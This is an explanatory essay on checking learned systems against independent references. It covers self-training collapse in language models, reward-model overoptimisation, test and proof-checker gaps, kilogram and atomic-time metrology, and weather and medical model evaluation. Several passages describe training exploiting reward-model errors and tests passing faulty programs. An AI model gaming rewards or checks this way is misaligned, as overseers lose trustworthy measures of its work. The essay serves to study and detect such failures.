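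Small training sets also seem to prevent the general collapse. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, with 600 updates each. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but sets of 512 or more led to collapse. They suggest that a small set changes how the model answers those problems without changing its behaviour much elsewhere. The KL divergence from the original model supports this, as it was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32.

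They then chose 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 updates, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet accuracy on separate competition problems improved. So "safe" here means only that the model kept its general ability, not that its answers to the training problems were right. This distinction matters for *test-time reinforcement learning*, in which developers train a model on the same questions they want it to answer.

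### Safeguards during training

A simple safeguard is to stop the votes from changing as the model changes. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, stored the results, and trained on those fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and the model performed comparably to one trained with repeated voting. They also delayed collapse by using only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, which they could identify without true labels by their high initial agreement. Neither method corrects answers that the original model got confidently wrong.

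Another approach gives rare answers a bonus so that they don't disappear. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how large this bonus must be. Suppose seven of eight answers are the same. Each of the seven gets the majority reward of 1 plus a small bonus of *c* ln(8/7), and the eighth gets only a bonus of *c* ln 8. The rare answer scores higher if *c* ln 7 is greater than 1, so *c* must exceed about 0.51.

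Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that half of the initial majority answers were wrong. After 200 updates without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of the tracked problems had collapsed onto one answer. With *c* at 0.6, the figure was at most 2% in all six runs. The training algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. When they added the same bonus after that division instead of before it, between 62% and 77% of the tracked problems collapsed.

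The bonus preserved correct answers without making them the model's usual answers. With the bonus, at least one of 32 attempts was correct for 71% of problems, compared with 56% without it. But a single attempt was correct only 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% without the bonus and 35.4% before training. Hwang and Hwang prove, in a simplified model of one question, that exploration which treats all answers alike cannot change how they rank by probability. Such exploration can keep a correct minority answer available, but the system needs other information to choose it.

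An outside tool can provide that information. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second language model turn each solution into a short program. A code interpreter ran the program, and if the result matched the solution's answer, that answer counted as several votes instead of one. If the earlier example had 100 answers and each confirmed answer counted as five votes, confirming just two of the 35 correct answers would give them 43 votes in total, enough to beat the 40 unconfirmed wrong ones.

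This method did better than ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics benchmarks, although several of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The benefit was much clearer on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Ordinary voting reduced accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checking solutions with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

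If the second model misreads the problem in the same way as the first, the interpreter can correctly run a program for the wrong problem and confirm a wrong answer. In one test, the verifier judged only about 73% of solutions correctly, and counting only the confirmed answers was less reliable than counting every answer and giving the confirmed ones extra votes. Liao and colleagues found that voting with a very weak verifier could be less stable than ordinary voting.

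### Learned reward models

Many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, have no single answer to vote on or check. For these tasks, developers often collect human judgements of which of two responses is better, then train a *reward model* to predict those judgements. The judgements come from outside the language model but reach it only through another learned system, so training can favour responses that the reward model scores too highly.

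In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold standard. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised language models to score highly on the smaller reward models. The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

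One of their methods was to generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score. Its gain in gold score approximately followed the formula

$$d(a - bd),$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The gold score is highest when *d* is *a*/2*b*, and at *a*/*b* the whole gain has disappeared. The smaller model's own score does not show where this peak is.

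Averaging the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, removes only the errors that are separate to each model, not the errors they share. Suppose the true quality of responses, the shared error and each model's separate error all vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If one reward model picks the best of 100 responses, the chosen response is on average 1.45 units better than a typical one, and its shared error also averages 1.45 units. With a very large ensemble, the separate errors average out, and both the true gain and the shared error rise to 1.77 units. The shared error rises because the ensemble selects more strongly for everything its members have in common.

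In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that cautious ways of combining the scores, together with a small KL penalty, prevented the decline in their tests. In *Helping or Herding?*, published the same year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their reward models differed from the start of initial training than when they differed only in the final stage. Some errors still occurred in every member of an ensemble, and the language model learned to exploit them.

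Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found that removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. When language models were trained directly on human comparisons, their quality still declined after too much optimisation. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, also warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

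A learned judge can also fail to find correct answers that are available. Hwang and Hwang used a reward model, trained to score reasoning steps, to choose one of 32 solutions to each problem. It chose a correct solution for 60.3% of problems when the solutions came from the original model, before training, 56.9% when they came from the model trained with the bonus for rare answers, and 52.6% when they came from the model trained without it.

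### Using labelled questions to decide when to stop

A small set of questions with known answers can show when self-training has begun to do harm. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and chose the point in training at which accuracy on those problems was highest. Performance on the other test sets was close to its best at the same point. The researchers used these labels only to decide when to stop training.

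A fixed number of updates is a poor substitute for labels. In one of He and colleagues' tests, seven models collapsed after anywhere from 14 to 195 updates. He and colleagues propose the number of updates before collapse as a measure of how suitable a model is for further training, and say it needs no true labels. However, they define collapse as the point where the accuracy of the model's self-assigned rewards falls below 1%, and measuring that accuracy requires the true answers.

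Developers can save a copy of the model at regular intervals and measure its accuracy on the same labelled questions each time. With one answer to each of 174 questions and an accuracy of 30%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. A small change between two checks is therefore weak evidence of a real change, though using the same questions each time removes some of the noise. A reasonable rule is to stop training when accuracy has stayed below its best value for several checks in a row, then return to the best saved copy. The interval between checks has to be much shorter than the time a collapse might take.

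The decision to stop training should depend on a sustained fall in accuracy, not on a widening gap between agreement and accuracy. The gap grows from 5 to 89 points in the worked example, but it can also grow during useful training, for instance if agreement rises from 50% to 95% while accuracy rises from 40% to 60%. A widening gap is still a reason to check accuracy more often.

An outside verifier can check far more answers than people can label, so it is useful for the training reward. But once it affects the reward, training can exploit its mistakes, and the verifier's approval rate is no longer an independent measure of progress. The labelled questions should therefore stay out of training and the verifier's development. Choosing the best of many saved copies by their scores on these questions also makes the chosen copy's accuracy look slightly too high, so the final accuracy figure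 should come from new labelled questions.

The labelled questions also have to represent the questions whose answers people will use. In He and colleagues' test with 32 difficult problems, accuracy on outside competition problems improved while the majority answers to the training problems all became wrong. A stopping rule based only on the outside problems would have let training continue. Developers who wanted answers to those 32 problems would have needed to check some of the answers directly.

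## Choose an external reference

No internal check can detect the harmful errors listed at the end of the audit above, so finding them requires an external reference. A good reference meets five conditions.

1. **It measures the same quantity as the system.** Flu Trends estimated the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, which is also what ILINet reports. Hospital admissions would have been a worse reference, because a more severe virus raises admissions even if the number of visits stays the same.
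2. **Its errors have different causes.** A second sensor with the same kind of detector fails this condition, and so may a second language model trained on much the same text.
3. **It has a known uncertainty.** This includes how fast the reference itself might drift.
4. **It covers the cases that matter.** A monitor in clean air cannot show how a calibration performs in dust.
5. **It arrives soon enough.** The system's error keeps growing while its operators wait for results.

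For detecting drift, a constant error in the reference does less harm than a changing one. If the system's error in week *t* is $S_t$ and the reference's error is $R_t$, the gap is

$$g_t = S_t - R_t + \text{noise}.$$

When $R_t$ is constant, the gap starts at the wrong level but still grows as fast as the system's error. If the system drifts by 0.1 unit a week and the reference drifts by 0.06 in the same direction, the gap grows by only 0.04 a week. If both drift at the same rate, the gap does not grow.

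Operators can also work out how long they can wait for a reference result. Suppose the three sensors on the wall drift upward by 0.1 unit a week and become misleading once they read 3 units too high, which takes 30 weeks. If it takes 20 weeks of comparisons to distinguish the trend from noise, each result has to arrive within 10 weeks of the measurement.

### Traceability

A reference is useful only if we have some reason to trust it. In metrology, the science of measurement, that reason is *traceability*, a documented, unbroken chain of comparisons between a measurement and an accepted standard, with a stated uncertainty at each step. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the example of weighing a pound of potatoes. A shop calibrates its balance with a metal weight, whose mass someone has compared with that of another weight, and so on back to the standard. In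 NIST's *Calibration of Mass Standards*, the chain runs from an internationally agreed value of the kilogram to a pool of metal kilograms, then to working standards, and finally to customers' weights.

Each comparison adds uncertainty. If the errors at each step are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_k^2}.$$

For example, the agreed value of the kilogram has a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms (µg). If comparing a customer's kilogram with the laboratory's standards adds 5 µg, the total uncertainty is √(20² + 5²), or about 21 µg. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) quotes this as its typical figure.

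The largest term dominates, so improving the other steps makes little difference. The formula also leaves out any change since the last comparison, unless someone has added a term for it. BIPM's own working standards show how large that change can be.

### The kilogram

Until May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a single piece of platinum-iridium, the international prototype. Its mass was therefore one kilogram by definition, even if the metal gained or lost material. BIPM compared it with its official copies only a few times, and over about a century the copies gained about 50 µg on average relative to it. NIST's *Kilogram* says that the prototype might have been losing mass instead, but that a combination of both is more likely.

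It was impossible to tell from the weighings which objects had changed, because they measured only differences in mass. If a copy became 50 µg heavier relative to the prototype, the copy could have gained 50 µg, the prototype could have lost 50 µg, or the copy could have gained 25 µg while the prototype lost 25 µg. Dirt was even harder to detect, because it built up almost equally on all the objects. When BIPM cleaned the prototype and its six official copies in 2014, the seven objects lost an average of 15 µg, with a standard deviation of only 2 µg. Comparing them with one another before cleaning would have revealed very little of this dirt.

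BIPM rarely used the prototype, because handling could damage it. From 1992 until the 2014 campaign, BIPM relied on a set of working standards to calibrate other countries' kilograms. *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) reports that when BIPM compared these standards with the prototype again, every one had lost mass, by between 18 and 88 µg. Staff had noticed that some were losing more than others, but comparing the standards with each other could not show the loss they shared. BIPM's unit of mass was therefore off by 35 µg, five times the 7 µg uncertainty it had estimated in 2013.

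The standards that BIPM had used most had lost the most mass, which suggested wear. In 2015 BIPM introduced three levels of use, so it could check its everyday standards against others it used much less often. Stock (2021), in *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*, also reports that BIPM greatly reduced the total number of weighings.

The error spread down the chain to the US national kilogram, K20, and its check standard, K4. When BIPM measured them in 2010 and 2011, their values were 45 and 53 µg higher than in 1999. Kubarych and Abbott (2014) explain in *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States* that NIST's own comparisons of K20 with K4 had detected nothing because the two values had changed by nearly the same amount. They treated the whole increase as a change in the American kilograms.

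However, BIPM later issued corrections because its working standards had become lighter while it kept using mass values that were too high for them, which made other kilograms seem too heavy. *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes*, from Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, gives a correction of about −4 µg for calibrations in 2003, growing roughly linearly to −35 µg for 2013. Interpolating between those figures gives about −26 µg for 2010, so more than half of K20's apparent gain probably came from the reference.

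Few users of ordinary weights would have noticed the change. The International Committee for Weights and Measures, CIPM (2015), noted that national institutes claimed uncertainties of 28 to 1,850 µg for calibrating a kilogram. BIPM had a mathematical model that explained the change, and it promised to update its certificates for 2003 to 2013.

Comparisons with the prototype revealed the drift that the working standards shared, but not any drift in the prototype itself. The 2019 redefinition of the kilogram removed this problem by fixing the value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics. Laboratories now have two main ways to measure mass without the prototype. A *Kibble balance* compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that depends on the Planck constant. The *X-ray crystal density* method adds up the masses of all the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere.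 These methods are so different that they are unlikely to share every error. In the latest international comparison, which ended in December 2025, six institutes used Kibble balances, one used a related device called a joule balance, and three used silicon spheres, according to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025).

The results still differ by more than the institutes consider satisfactory, so the institutes use an agreed value based on the last three comparisons. These put the old prototype at 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 µg below one kilogram, an average of 14.9 µg. The previous agreed value was 7 µg below, and a committee limited the change to 5 µg to keep the world's mass measurements stable. The value has therefore been 12 µg below one kilogram since March 2026 (BIPM, *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026*, 2026). Its standard uncertainty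 is 20 µg, so it is not clear evidence that the prototype has changed.

Calibrations became less precise when they stopped depending on the prototype kilogram. A typical uncertainty was 5 µg when BIPM measured against the prototype and is now 21 µg, but the 5 µg figure did not include any change in the prototype itself.

### Atomic time

International Atomic Time combines a large group of clocks with a much smaller group of references. BIPM's *Establishment of International Atomic Time and Coordinated Universal Time* describes a calculation that uses about 450 atomic clocks at more than 80 timing centres. The centres report clock readings at five-day intervals, and BIPM combines them into a weighted average, the *free atomic time scale*. BIPM chooses the weights and predicts each clock's behaviour to make the average as stable as possible over long periods. At this stage, it does not try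 to match the average's second to the official second, which is defined by a particular frequency of caesium atoms.

About 20 primary and secondary frequency standards provide an external reference for the free average of the world's atomic clocks. These instruments measure the length of the second directly, with corrections for known effects such as gravity and thermal radiation. BIPM compares the average with them, then corrects its rate to produce International Atomic Time.

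The free average has run without this correction since 1977, and its second differs from the official one by several parts in 10¹³, according to *Absolute frequency measurement with uncertainty below $1\times 10^{-15}$ using International Atomic Time* (2016). Each part in 10¹³ amounts to about 3 microseconds a year, which is a large error for an atomic clock.

The clocks in the group also tended to age in similar ways. BIPM found that, as a result, the frequency of their average drifted by about 1.3 parts in 10¹⁷ a day. *The unit of time* (2019) reports that International Atomic Time is now accurate to about 2 parts in 10¹⁶. Drift at the earlier rate would add up to that much in about 15 days. Adding more clocks of the same kinds would not have helped. In August 2011 BIPM began to include ageing in its predictions for each clock, but it still steers the result.

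Each steering change in rate is about as large as the average's own random fluctuations, so users do not see a sudden jump. BIPM also publishes the difference in rate between the free average and International Atomic Time. Operators of a learned system can likewise correct its estimates with a reference and store the uncorrected ones, so that the corrections do not hide how far the system has drifted.

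Combining many clocks produces a stable time scale, one that changes little from month to month. The time scale must also be compared with frequency standards to make it correct, meaning close to the standard.

### References for learned systems

Few learned systems have a reference as good as a frequency standard. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They list a lack of high-quality ground truth (known correct answers) and the difficulty of detecting drift among the barriers to checking whether a system still works. One paper they quote describes labels for systems in use as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Workshop participants also asked how to tell when a model has become stale and whether anyone had set a baseline for its performance. The report collects practitioners'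 views rather than measuring how common each problem is, and it deals mainly with generative AI.

Four kinds of reference are available for at least some systems, with different strengths.

| Reference | Cost | Delay | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference instrument | High to buy and maintain, low per reading | Minutes to weeks | Only the places where it operates | Small after calibration, but it can drift |
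| Later outcome | Low if someone already records it | Days to years | Only cases that someone follows up | Missing or wrong records |
| Label from an expert who has not seen the output | High per case | Hours to weeks | Any case an expert can judge, in small numbers | Disagreements and shared mistakes |
| Running code or checking a proof | Low per case once the tests or formal statement exist | Seconds to hours | Only tasks with a checkable result | Wrong or incomplete tests or statements |

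Later outcomes are a good reference for forecasts. You can check tomorrow's temperature forecast with a thermometer in a day, but a prediction of five-year survival takes five years to check, and the developers may have replaced the model by then. Some outcomes are never observed. A bank that rejects a loan application does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid, so its repayment records cover only the people it accepted.

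Experts can judge cases that have no recorded outcome, but they should do so before seeing the system's answer, which could influence them. Their mistakes also change the result in a predictable way. If a system chooses between two categories and is right with probability *a*, and an expert is independently wrong with probability *e*, they agree with probability

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

If the reference is an expert who is wrong 5% of the time, a system with 90% accuracy appears to have 86%. If its accuracy falls to 80%, it appears to have 77%. Both figures are too low, but 9 points of the 10-point fall are still visible. This calculation fails if the expert and the system tend to make the same mistakes, because the apparent accuracy can then be too high. Having two experts label some of the same cases shows how often they disagree, but not how often both are wrong.

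### What mechanical verification leaves out

Running code and checking proofs are attractive because they are fast and repeatable. But both compare an answer with something written by a person or another system, which may not match what the user wanted.

Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the test checks only that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list passes. Adding a check that the output contains the same numbers as the input fixes this fault. Tests can also be too strict and reject correct programs, for example by requiring a particular order for items that tie.

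A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it does not check whether that statement expresses the original question. If a translation of a theorem mistakenly requires a number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3, the resulting statement is automatically true because no such number exists, and proving it does not establish the intended theorem. Other translation errors are less obvious. In Lean, a widely used proof language, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a translation that overlooks this can change the meaning of a statement.

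Developers can estimate how often their tests accept faulty programs by planting known faults in correct programs and counting how many the tests miss. If the tests accept 8 of 100 faulty programs, the miss rate for faults of that sort is about 8%. An expert can also compare a random sample of the system's accepted answers with the original requests. Only this second method can reveal a requirement that nobody thought to test.

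### Decide which cases to measure

References are usually too expensive to use on every case, so they have to be applied to a sample. The easiest cases to obtain are often a poor choice. Participants in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues warned of the *streetlight effect*, the tendency to search where data are already available. They also expected most people to ignore automatic requests for feedback unless they were unhappy. A rising number of complaints can be a useful warning, but it does not measure the error rate.

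The plan should start with cases drawn at random from everything the system handles. A random sample can reveal problems that nobody predicted, including mistakes the system makes with high confidence, and it gives an unbiased estimate of the average gap. Operators should draw the sample the same way throughout, so that a change in the gap does not come from a change in sampling.

Random sampling is inefficient for rare cases. If a type of case makes up 1% of the total, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Operators should add extra cases where an error would do most harm or where drift is most likely, such as after a model update, at the start of a new season, or among inputs unlike the training data. They can use warnings from internal checks to choose some of these extra cases, but should not let the warnings affect the random sample.

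The two samples need different weights in the overall result. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of ordinary cases and 30% of high-risk ones, and 5% of all cases are high-risk. The true error rate is

$$0.95 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 6.25\%.$$

Suppose an operator measures 100 random cases and adds 100 high-risk ones. The combined sample has about 95 ordinary cases and 105 high-risk ones, and its unweighted error rate is about 18%. If the operator adds more high-risk cases each month, that rate rises even if the system has not changed. Operators can avoid this by calculating the error rate for each group and weighting it by the group's share of all cases. More generally, they can record each case's chance of selection and weight the case by one divided by that chance, as long as every case has some chance of selection.

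### A reference for the air sensors

The reference for the three sensors on the wall has to measure the mass of fine particles per cubic metre in the same air over the same period. If the reference were a monitor across town, the gap between its readings and the sensors' readings would include real differences in pollution.

Another light-scattering sensor would also be a poor choice. It might reveal ageing in the first three, but it could read low along with them in dust. A *filter sampler* instead draws a measured volume of air through a filter, which a laboratory weighs before and after. Some regulatory-grade monitors also use light scattering, so a regulatory-grade monitor may still share the sensors' errors.

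The sampler's result is traceable through both mass and volume. At a typical flow of 16.7 litres a minute, it draws in about 24 cubic metres of air a day, so a concentration of 10 µg per cubic metre leaves 240 µg on the filter. BIPM's 35 µg error in a kilogram would change that mass by less than a hundred-thousandth of a microgram. A 5% error in the flow meter would change the concentration by about 0.5 µg per cubic metre, as much as the sensors drift in five weeks. Checking the flow regularly is therefore far more useful than improving the mass standard.

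The filter gives one average per day, and the laboratory may take several weeks to report it. A three-week delay lets the shared error grow by another 0.3 units, which is acceptable if errors become misleading at 3 units. The filter would be too slow to warn people about smoke the same afternoon. A continuous monitor that does not rely on light scattering would give faster results but costs more to keep on site.

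An owner who can borrow a filter sampler could run it beside the sensors on two randomly chosen days each month, with extra runs on smoky and dusty days and after any change to the calibration. The owner can use the random days to estimate the average gap between the sensors and the sampler, but should average the dusty days separately because a calibration that works in smoke can still fail in dust. In a network with many sites, the owner should also choose the site at random, since sensors can age differently in different climates.

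## Keep the reference free of the system's own errors

A reference that is independent when operators choose it can become contaminated later. This can happen in four ways.

- The reference and the system share a data source or a model. For example, the owner of the three air sensors might fill missing days in the filter record with the sensors' own readings.
- The people who produce the reference see the system's output. A doctor who has just read a model's diagnosis may be more likely to record the same one.
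- The system changes the outcome. If an alarming flu estimate sends worried people with coughs to their doctors, the official figure rises towards the estimate.
- The reference data enter the system's training, so the system reproduces them without being equally accurate elsewhere.

Suppose a reference takes on a fraction *c* of the system's error *S*. The average gap is then

$$g = (1-c)S.$$

If the reference shares a fraction *c* of the system's error, the gap between them is only 1 − *c* times that error. A constant *c* makes drift look slower than it is, and a changing *c* can move the gap in the opposite direction from the error. For example, if the error grows from 2 to 3 units while *c* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the gap falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

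### How a weather analysis is made

AI weather models often share a source with the reference used to check them. Most learn from ERA5, a dataset from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and researchers often score them against the same dataset. No instrument can measure the whole atmosphere at once, so weather centres combine millions of observations with a short forecast from a few hours earlier, known as the background. The result is an *analysis*, a best estimate of temperature, wind, humidity and pressure across a global grid. A *reanalysis* applies one version of this procedure to decades of past observations, and ERA5 is the standard one.

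For one quantity at one place, a simplified analysis is

$$x_a = x_f + w(y - x_f),$$

where $x_f$ is the background forecast, *y* is an observation, and *w* is the weight of the observation, between 0 and 1. If the observation is right on average and the forecast is too high by *S*, the analysis is too high by (1 − *w*)*S*. The gap between the forecast and the analysis is only *wS*.

Suppose a forecast model is 2 degrees too warm over an ocean where *w* is 0.25. The analysis is then 1.5 degrees too warm, so comparing the forecast with it shows only half a degree of the error. Where there are no observations, the comparison shows none of the error. Real weather centres estimate millions of values together, but they combine forecasts and observations in much the same way.

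An AI model can also acquire these errors in training. Where observations are sparse, ERA5 depends heavily on ECMWF's physical model, so an AI model trained to reproduce ERA5 also learns the physical model's errors. Scoring the AI model against ERA5 will not reveal them.

### Forecasts scored against a learned analysis

In *HealDA*, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual analysis procedure with a neural network that turns a day of observations into a global analysis in under a second on one graphics processor. The network does not take a background forecast as input, but the researchers trained it to reproduce ERA5. They used its analyses to start existing AI forecast models. They expressed differences in accuracy as lead time, so a system is a day behind another if its five-day forecast is only as good as the other's six-day forecast.

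Gupta and colleagues scored the same forecasts against both ERA5 and HealDA's own analysis. For humidity about three kilometres up, forecasts that started from HealDA were about 18 hours behind the others when ERA5 was the reference. When HealDA's analysis was the reference, every system appeared to improve by 12 to 24 hours, including ECMWF's physical model. They point out that the advantages claimed for recent learned analysis systems are about this size, and that conventional forecasting took about a decade to improve by 24 hours.

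The forecasts had not changed, but HealDA's humidity maps were smoother than ERA5's. Suppose a forecast's large-scale error is typically 1 unit, and the atmosphere also has unpredictable fine detail that varies by 0.75 units. A smooth forecast has an error of √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 units against a detailed reference, but only 1 unit against a smooth one. If the forecast has just as much fine detail as the atmosphere, but all in the wrong places, switching to the smooth reference lowers its error from 1.46 to 1.25 units. If a forecast and a reference both always give the long-term average, they agree perfectly even though the forecast is useless.

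The effect of changing the reference depends on the quantity. Geopotential at the 500 hPa pressure level, which describes the level's height, varies mostly over large distances. Its scores stayed almost the same or got slightly worse when the reference changed.

Scoring each system against its own analysis is standard practice for physical models under World Meteorological Organization (WMO) rules. The table shows how this affected the scores of two systems in 2022: ECMWF's physical ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and FourCastNet3, an AI ensemble started from HealDA. The values are continuous ranked probability scores, which measure the error of a forecast that gives a range of possible values, so lower is better.

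| Quantity and lead time | ECMWF, against ERA5 | ECMWF, against own analysis | AI, against ERA5 | AI, against own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 2 m, 1 day | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Temperature at 850 hPa, 1 day | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Geopotential at 500 hPa, 5 days | 115 | 114 | 138 | 138 |

For temperature at 2 metres, the AI system did slightly better than the physical system when both were scored against ERA5, but the two tied when each was scored against its own analysis, so the change helped the physical system more. Scoring each system against its own analysis makes them hard to compare because the targets differ, though it does not always favour AI.

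Gupta and colleagues recommend one common reference that does not come from machine learning, such as observations, an operational analysis or ERA5. Using ERA5 prevents a system from benefiting from its own blurred analysis, but ERA5 is not independent of HealDA and FourCastNet3, because both were trained on it. The researchers also compared six-hour forecasts with observations that the analysis had not used. Forecasts started from HealDA had slightly larger errors than forecasts started from ERA5 for every quantity, especially high-altitude wind.

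### Forecasts scored against weather stations

In *MAUSAM*, Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025) evaluated seven AI models over India. They say the usual practice of scoring models against the kind of data they trained on is circular. They compared 2022 forecasts of surface temperature and wind with measurements from 458 weather stations. The average error was 15% to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. For forecasts 15 days ahead, it was about twice as large.

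The models' scores also reflected their training. Most had their smallest errors against ERA5. Aurora, which was trained on many datasets, had its smallest errors against forecasts from ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. So did GraphCast beyond the first day, probably because its developers had fine-tuned it on data from that model.

However, some of the extra error against stations comes from the stations. A thermometer measures the air at one point, but these models predict a value for a grid cell about 25 kilometres across. Suppose a forecast's error for the cell is typically 1.5 degrees, and the station differs from the cell by another 1.2 degrees because of its own errors and local conditions. If the two are independent, the forecast's error against the station is √(1.5² + 1.2²), or 1.92 degrees. That is 28% larger than its error for the cell, even though the model has not inherited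 any errors from ERA5.

The difference between station and cell cannot easily explain the result at 15 days. If the forecast error grew to 3 degrees, the same difference would add only about 8%. Something else probably contributed, but the comparison cannot show how much came from errors the models learned from ERA5.

Rain is even harder to check. The models predicted slightly more rain over the season than India's gauges recorded, and Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri suspect that the gauges missed some because of wind, splashing and sparse coverage. The models also predicted too little heavy rain. If the gauges read low, the models' shortfall in heavy rain is larger than it appears.

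Forecasters need to score forecasts against both analyses and station measurements. An analysis covers oceans and other places with few stations, and its grid matches the forecast's. Station measurements have not passed through a forecast model. To detect drift, operators should use the same stations throughout so that local differences stay roughly constant. They should also record any station move or change of instrument.

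### Comparisons with several analyses

Checking a model against analyses from several centres reduces the advantage it gets from its own centre's analysis. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a WMO-supported comparison of physical, AI and hybrid models, using ten-day forecasts from 122 start dates in 2024. The project calculates errors separately against analyses from five centres and gives each analysis equal weight.

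This cannot remove errors that all five analyses share. For example, many centres use the same satellites, and their models may have similar weaknesses. Even a large difference between two analyses may understate their errors. The *HealDA* paper makes this point about ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, which share much of their input data.

Five of the six AI models in the comparison had trained on ERA5. Most of the models had a cold bias at mid-levels that grew steadily during the forecast. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues suggest that this may come from temperature differences between ERA5 and the analyses used later in training. The sixth model, a German one trained on a different reanalysis, had a stable bias. This is only weak evidence for the explanation, because that model's training also differed in other ways.

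The choice of reference does not always change the conclusion. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's physical model, using forecasts for 2020. The AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. The results were broadly consistent when the researchers used ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference instead of ERA5. A peculiarity of ERA5 is therefore less likely to explain the result, but the two references come from versions of the same forecasting system and may share errors. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that both references contain errors that their scores do not account for.

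### Learned analyses that use their own forecasts

A learned analysis can also use its own previous forecast as its background. Each forecast then affects the next analysis, and the next forecast starts from that analysis.

Suppose each forecast adds a bias *b*, and the analysis gives unbiased observations a weight of *w*. If the bias before each analysis settles at *B*, the analysis reduces it to (1 − *w*)*B* and the next forecast adds *b* again, so

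$$B = (1-w)B + b, \qquad B = \frac{b}{w}.$$

The gap between the forecast and the new analysis is *wB*, which equals *b*, so it shows only the bias added in the latest cycle and not the accumulated bias.

For example, let *b* be 0.1 degree. In a region with many observations, where *w* is 0.5, the forecast settles at 0.2 degree too warm. In a region with few observations, where *w* is 0.1, it settles at 1 degree too warm. The gap is 0.1 degree in both regions. If the first region lost most of its observations and *w* fell to 0.1, the gap would at first drop to 0.02 degree, just as the forecast's warm bias began to grow.

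Withheld observations can reveal the accumulated bias. In *FuXiWeather2*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a learned analysis on its own six-hour forecasts and evaluated it from July 2023 to June 2024 against radio-occultation data from a commercial provider. *Radio occultation* measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites, which depends on temperature, pressure and humidity. The researchers kept the provider's data out of training, and none of the systems in the comparison had used the data.

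Below 300 hPa (an altitude of about nine kilometres), the learned analysis had smaller errors against these radio-occultation data than ERA5 and two operational analyses. This is good evidence that the system can remain accurate for a year while running on its own forecasts. But the system had used radio-occultation data from other satellites, so the check might miss an error common to all such data. All the analyses had a similar negative bias near the surface, and the comparison cannot show whether the error was in the analyses or in the occultation data.

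When the analyses had already used the observations, Xu and colleagues compared 12-hour forecasts with later measurements. This is better than comparing an analysis with its own inputs, but a station that always reads too high can still bias both the forecast and the later measurement.

The FuXiWeather2 paper also reports that the system beat ECMWF's physical model on 91% of the measures used for forecasts up to ten days ahead, but those scores compare each system's forecasts with its own analysis. The withheld observations support the claim about the analysis much more strongly than the claim about ten-day forecasts.

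### Medical predictions that change the outcome

A medical warning can change what happens to a patient, and therefore the outcome used to check the model. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% risk of a serious complication without further treatment, so about 300 would have one. The hospital treats all of them, which halves the risk, and only 150 have the complication. The model now appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two, although it was correct about the risk without the extra treatment.

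The gap can grow even if neither the patients nor the model changes. If a fraction *f* of these patients receive the treatment, the observed rate is

$$0.30(1 - 0.5f).$$

As staff learn to trust the warnings and *f* rises from 20% to 100%, the observed rate falls from 27% to 15%. An alarm set on the gap would signal drift even though the hospital has only become better at responding.

Treatment can also hide real drift. If the untreated risk doubles to 60% and the model still predicts 30%, treating everyone brings the observed rate down to 30% and makes the model appear perfectly calibrated.

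Retraining on these outcomes can cause harm. A new model that does not account for treatment may learn that patients like these have a 15% risk. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, it will stop treating these patients, and complications will return to 300.

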